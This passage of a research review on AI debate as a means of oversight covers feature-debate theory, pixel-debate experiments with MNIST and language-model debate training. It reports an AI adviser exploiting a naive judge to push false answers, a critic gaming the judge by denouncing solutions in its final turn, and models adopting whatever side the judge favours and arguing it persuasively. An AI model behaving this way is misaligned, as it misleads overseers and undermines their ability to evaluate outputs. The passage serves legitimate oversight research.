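The main result still holds after the correction. Each further pass cuts the bound nearly in half, and n is roughly √(2N), so the error still falls exponentially with the square root of the number of rounds. With partly completed passes included, the corrected bound is at least as good as the published one from 51 rounds onwards, and 47 rounds are enough to bring the error below 1% of L. Kovařík and Carey note that they use halving weights only for convenience and that other weights give similar results.

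Li and colleagues measure sensitivity separately for each argument instead of fixing one set of weights for the whole question. Their measure, fractional block sensitivity, equals 4 in the earlier example of the two-thirds majority of papers, which matches the opponent's one in four chance in that example. If every claim breaks down in this way and the debate goes three levels deep, the number of repetitions needed to catch a lie reliably is proportional to 4³ = 64, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking them all would mean checking 99³, or about 970,000.

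### Which real questions qualify

Kovařík and Carey suggest that treating evidence as independent is often a reasonable approximation when people weigh pros and cons, as in choosing a car, and an especially good one for questionnaire answers from unconnected respondents. They describe independent evidence and gradually changing answers as restrictive conditions, and leave it to future work to find out which real debates meet either one.

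Surveys fit the independence assumption well but are a poor subject for a feature debate. Suppose 80 out of 100 respondents favour a proposal, and every response has the same strength. In a three-round debate, one debater reveals three responses in favour and the other reveals three against. These cancel exactly, so the judge's belief stays where it started. It first moves in round 21, when the debater arguing against the proposal has no responses left to reveal. A judge who read six responses at random would see a majority in favour about 91% of the time.

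Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, studied how a judge could do better by setting rules in advance. In their example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity, and has time to check four historical examples from each of two economists. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8. Both can easily supply four, so the politician can't tell who is right just by counting them.

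The politician can instead announce a preference for examples from countries with seven letters in their names. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have suitable ones. In Heckett and Conitzer's full version, the politician marks about one in 222 of the possible sets of four examples at random and publishes the list. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 different sets, and on average about 162 of them are marked. The other economist can form only 70, and usually none is marked.

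A marked set beats an unmarked one, and the politician decides in advance, at random, which of any two marked sets would win. The better-supported economist then wins more than 99.99% of the time. This works only if each economist knows which examples the other has. If they don't, the politician can publish a random ranking of all the sets and choose whoever presents the higher-ranked one. By simple proportion, this picks the right side about 99.8% of the time. Both rules depend on how much choice each side had, which the naive judge in feature debate ignores.

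Pros and cons vary in strength, so they need not cancel out as survey responses do, but they are less likely to be independent. A reliable car also tends to hold its resale value, and a judge who counts these as separate advantages gives reliability too much weight. Speaking order provides a partial check on independence, because it should make no difference if the evidence is independent and both debaters choose well. In debates between language models, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a significant bias in favour of the second speaker.

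Proposition 13 requires knowing in advance how quickly the features lose importance. Kovařík and Carey thought this was rarely possible outside specific settings, such as surveys or choosing how many samples to take in an experiment. They expected most real debates to fall between these cases and the parity question. The answers to some important moral questions flip back and forth as parity does, and they thought debate might be a bad idea for those questions.

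## Experiments with pixels and with language models

Feature debate grew out of an experiment in which Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Both debaters see the whole image, and each names a digit. They then take turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees nothing else, until four or six pixels are showing. OpenAI explained at the time that the image stands for more information than a person could take in, and each pixel stands for one point in a discussion.

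The judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise digits from random non-black pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. In each debate, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the debater whose digit the judge rated higher won. The honest debater won on 85.2% of images with four pixels and 88.9% with six, averaged over the two speaking orders.

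To win on an image, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies, each in its own debate. But the liar had to commit to a digit in advance. This rule accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement from debate with four pixels and about half of it with six. When Irving and colleagues counted any wrong guess by the judge as a win for the liar, the honest debater won only 59.7% of the time with four pixels and 74.4% with six. A liar who hasn't committed can switch to whichever digit best fits the revealed pixels, so the honest debater has to rule out all nine at once.

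This game is nearly a feature debate. Each pixel is a feature, the debaters cannot misreport it, and the judge is naive because it treats the pixels as a random sample and is not told which digits the debaters claimed. The game differs in that there are ten possible answers instead of a continuous range, a debater either wins or loses, and the judge network only approximates the correct probabilities. The debaters may also reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater cannot disprove an 8 by showing black where the 8 would have ink. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably why the successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s.

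Two or three pixels per debater are far too few to determine which digit an image shows, so Proposition 9 offers no guarantee here. The game fails Kovařík and Carey's worst-case standard because the lying debater wins on more than a tenth of the images.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate in ordinary language whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal only one pixel, but this mattered little because an opponent could expose any lie about a pixel's colour by revealing that pixel. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult, provided the debaters knew how to play. They left formal experiments for later.

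### Kovařík's replication

In July 2019, four months before the preprint with Carey, Kovařík reported a replication of the digit experiment. He had done it with Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams work on research projects. They also extended the game to ten pixels and to Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

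The debaters chose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates continuations of the debate, called rollouts, before each move. Kovařík's team varied the number of rollouts from zero, which means choosing pixels at random, to 100,000. Their MNIST results closely matched those of 2018, and the honest debater won more often when the judge saw more pixels. Win rates were somewhat lower on Fashion-MNIST. The team attributed this to its larger number of non-black pixels, which give each debater more moves to search.

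Strong debaters take a lot of computation to run, so the team tested those with 10,000 or more rollouts on only 100 images. If the true win rate is 85%, the rate measured on 100 images can easily be off by seven percentage points. The team suggested that this might explain the apparent dip in win rate between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts.

Speaking second gave weak debaters a large advantage, but most of it disappeared as the debaters grew stronger. Kovařík's team conjectured that the advantage came from the search and not from the ability to respond to an opponent. Suppose an image has 100 non-black pixels and the debate lasts four moves. The last speaker has 97 pixels to choose from and can try them all. The first speaker faces about 94 million possible sequences, and a few hundred rollouts cover only a tiny fraction of them. More rollouts reduce the first speaker's disadvantage. In the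 2018 experiment, which used 10,000 rollouts per move, the honest debater did only about three points better when speaking second.

Kovařík and Carey's speaking-order test assumes that both debaters play optimally. If they don't, a large gap between the two orders may only mean that the debaters cannot look far enough ahead.

### What the win rate leaves out

Kovařík wanted to know whether a debater free to choose any answer would choose the true one. The true answer's win rate against randomly chosen rivals can be a misleading measure of this. Suppose an image shows a 4, and the answer 4 wins against eight of its nine rivals but loses to 9, which beats every other digit. Both debaters should then answer 9.

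He therefore defined the truth-promotion likelihood, the probability that a debater gives the true answer when following a randomly chosen Nash equilibrium of a payoff table. The table lists the value of the debate for every pair of answers. In the example with the 9, the likelihood is zero.

Kovařík's team did not measure the truth-promotion likelihood, because it would have taken more computing power. They reported the honest debater's win rate instead and warned that the two can differ. Either can be higher. Suppose an image shows a 4, and that 4 beats 7, 7 beats 9, 9 beats 4, and all three beat the remaining digits. The only equilibrium gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the truth-promotion likelihood is 1/3. The honest win rate is zero, because the lie 9 beats the truth. Now suppose that whoever speaks last always wins and the speaking order is random. The honest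 debater wins half the time, but all ten digits are equally good choices, so the likelihood is only 1/10.

### What debate is for

Kovařík distinguished three uses of debate. The first is to check an existing answer, either by having one AI argue that it is correct and another that it is wrong, or by requiring it to survive debates against a series of rivals. The second is to train a system by rewarding it for answers that win. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, was trained this way. The third is to get two capable systems to give useful answers. If each expects a reward for winning, both should answer well, and the person asking could adopt either answer without knowing who won.

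His team built a prototype of the training method. A neural network guessed the digit in an image, a debate tested the guess, and the team adjusted the network towards the guess only if the guess won. Although the network never saw the true labels, its accuracy rose significantly above the honest debater's win rate in the same debates, probably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out over many images.

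The prototype provides little evidence about debate between strong players, though. The debaters used only 100 rollouts, and Kovařík noted that training on debates of that strength gives results similar to training on random ones. The prototype also used labels indirectly, since this kind of judge learns to read pixels from labelled digits.

Almost five years later, Kovařík still found the purpose of debate unclear. Posting as VojtaKovarik in April 2024, he asked what problem it was meant to solve, how people intended to use it, and whether they thought it was promising. The only work he knew of that explained how to use it was the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. One reply was that debate is a way to evaluate outputs that humans couldn't evaluate unaided, and that this is worth studying regardless of whether it is used in training or afterwards. The objection in a further comment was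 that such generality makes debate hard to criticise, because a critic can't tell which application to examine.

### Judges that learn how the evidence was chosen

The judges in these experiments were all naive. In 2026 researchers returned to the pixel game to find out how much that matters. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. Unlike the earlier experiments, theirs included a lone adviser that named an answer and picked all four cells itself. In the debates, an opponent chose two of the four. The images came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The researchers also used a "whitened" version of each collection, processed to remove simple statistical differences between the classes.

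The adviser names whichever answer it can make the judge believe most strongly, whether or not that answer is right. The researchers used a quantilizer, a procedure that picks at random from an agent's best options instead of always taking the best one, to vary how hard the adviser tried. At the weakest setting, the adviser has no control over the cells, and its best choice is the answer that the judge rates highest on average over all 58,905 possible selections. At the strongest setting, it searches all of those selections for the most convincing one.

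The figures below are the percentage of images on which the agent proposing an answer gave the true one. They come from the strongest setting, with a frozen judge trained only on random cells.

| Images | No control over the cells | Lone adviser, full strength | Four-move debate, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 |
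| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 |

The lone adviser became less truthful the harder it optimised, losing between 3.1 and 22.8 points. The 58,905 selections often include one that makes a naive judge confident of something false, and a thorough search finds it. In a debate, the opponent's cells stop most such selections from misleading the judge, so accuracy stayed roughly level. But even at the most favourable setting, debate never beat the adviser that had no control over the cells by more than 2.9 points. The researchers concluded that the opponent mainly stopped the other agent from exploiting the judge's mistakes, and did not enable the judge to settle harder questions, which is the benefit expected from the complexity argument.

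The researchers then trained judges on the evidence that the agents chose, so that a judge could learn to allow for the selection. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, accuracy with a lone adviser was 75.5%, compared with 50.6% with the frozen judge. This gain may not come entirely from the judge learning to allow for the selection, because these judges also saw the adviser's answer, and the adviser searched only 1,296 selections. Debates with two cells per turn reached between 75.4% and 76.2%, about the same as the lone adviser. On MNIST, the lone adviser reached 94.4% and these debates reached between 93.4% and 94.1%. Debates in which the agents alternated single cells did worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

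An opponent was therefore most useful when the judge was naive. Kovařík and Carey assume a naive judge, which makes strategically chosen evidence look more dangerous than it would be to a judge that understood the game, but also leaves more harm for debate to prevent. Training a judge out of its naivety is harder in practice than in this experiment, which used the true answers to correct the judge. Irving and colleagues had kept their judge fixed because debate is supposed to work when nobody knows the truth.

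The same experiment tested whether a judge does better when it knows which agent revealed each cell, information that the naive judge ignores. When the judges could not see the agents' answers, those with this information were right on 92.3% of MNIST images in the two-turn version, while those that saw the cells in shuffled order were right on 87.0%. The difference disappeared when the judges could see the answers, so they may have used the information mostly to work out what the first agent was claiming.

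As in feature debate, when both agents were allowed to give the same answer, agents that agreed had no reason to reveal anything informative. The first agent still named the right digit in 88% to 94% of cases, but judges that could not see the answers were right only about 58% of the time, slightly worse than with random cells. To remedy this, the researchers let the opponent name its answer only after all the cells were showing.

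They also let the agents attach a one-bit message to each cell, with no fixed meaning, to see whether the judge could learn to use it as an argument. The agents mostly used the messages to repeat the answer, and accuracy hardly changed. All these results come from small networks and from images in which random evidence usually points to the truth, whereas random lines from a book would seldom help answer a specific question about it.

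### Training language models to debate

Kovařík and Carey's theorems describe debaters that play optimally. Language models have to learn to play, and Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether they do. They trained models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to defeat obfuscated arguments, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test on long passages.

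Each debate followed one chain of subclaims, and a stronger language model judged whether the last one was true. After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts. After every fifth batch, they trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and its behaviour barely changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the passage. Most of the work used a model with one billion parameters, but versions with three and eight billion did no better.

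Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and they describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't establish that, because even their largest model was tiny by current standards, the debates were shallow, and the rewards were noisy. Their prover hardly changed, so it can't show where the incentives would lead a capable one. The experiment does show that proving honesty is the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

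Training has gone better with larger models. One team trained a 30-billion-parameter model to propose solutions to competition mathematics problems and to criticise them, with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate than when the team trained the proposer to please the same judge without a critic. But the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. The team used a single random seed and had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison.

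In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating many solutions and selecting those that did best with a judge. It used 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles. Selecting for the judge's approval alone made the coding solutions less accurate, much as the lone adviser became less truthful when it searched harder. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally helped, but selecting the most damaging criticisms brought no clear further gain. The critic seems to have helped mainly by giving the judge a second view, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from stronger criticism.

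Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate worked better than a lone adviser in code, logic and mathematics only if the judge was above a certain level of capability.

### Arguing for what one believes

In feature debate, a debater is equally good at arguing for any answer and cares only about the reward. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this holds for language models. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, put each to four models several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs. The models then took three turns each debating one another before a weaker model.

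All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But on a typical question, the judge favoured the same side in about 85% of the debates, whoever argued for it. Many questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, also had an obvious answer. If the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, a model arguing for its own belief would have had the easier side. The experiment cannot separate that advantage from any difficulty in arguing insincerely. It also cannot show whether the true side won, because it had no correct answers to compare against.

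Another of its findings fits Kovařík and Carey's assumption well. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge likely to disagree with its beliefs, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to prefer, but without the description they rarely abandoned their own view. They also argued well for positions they did not hold. Another model, which compared individual arguments without being told what the debaters believed, rated the insincere ones clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.
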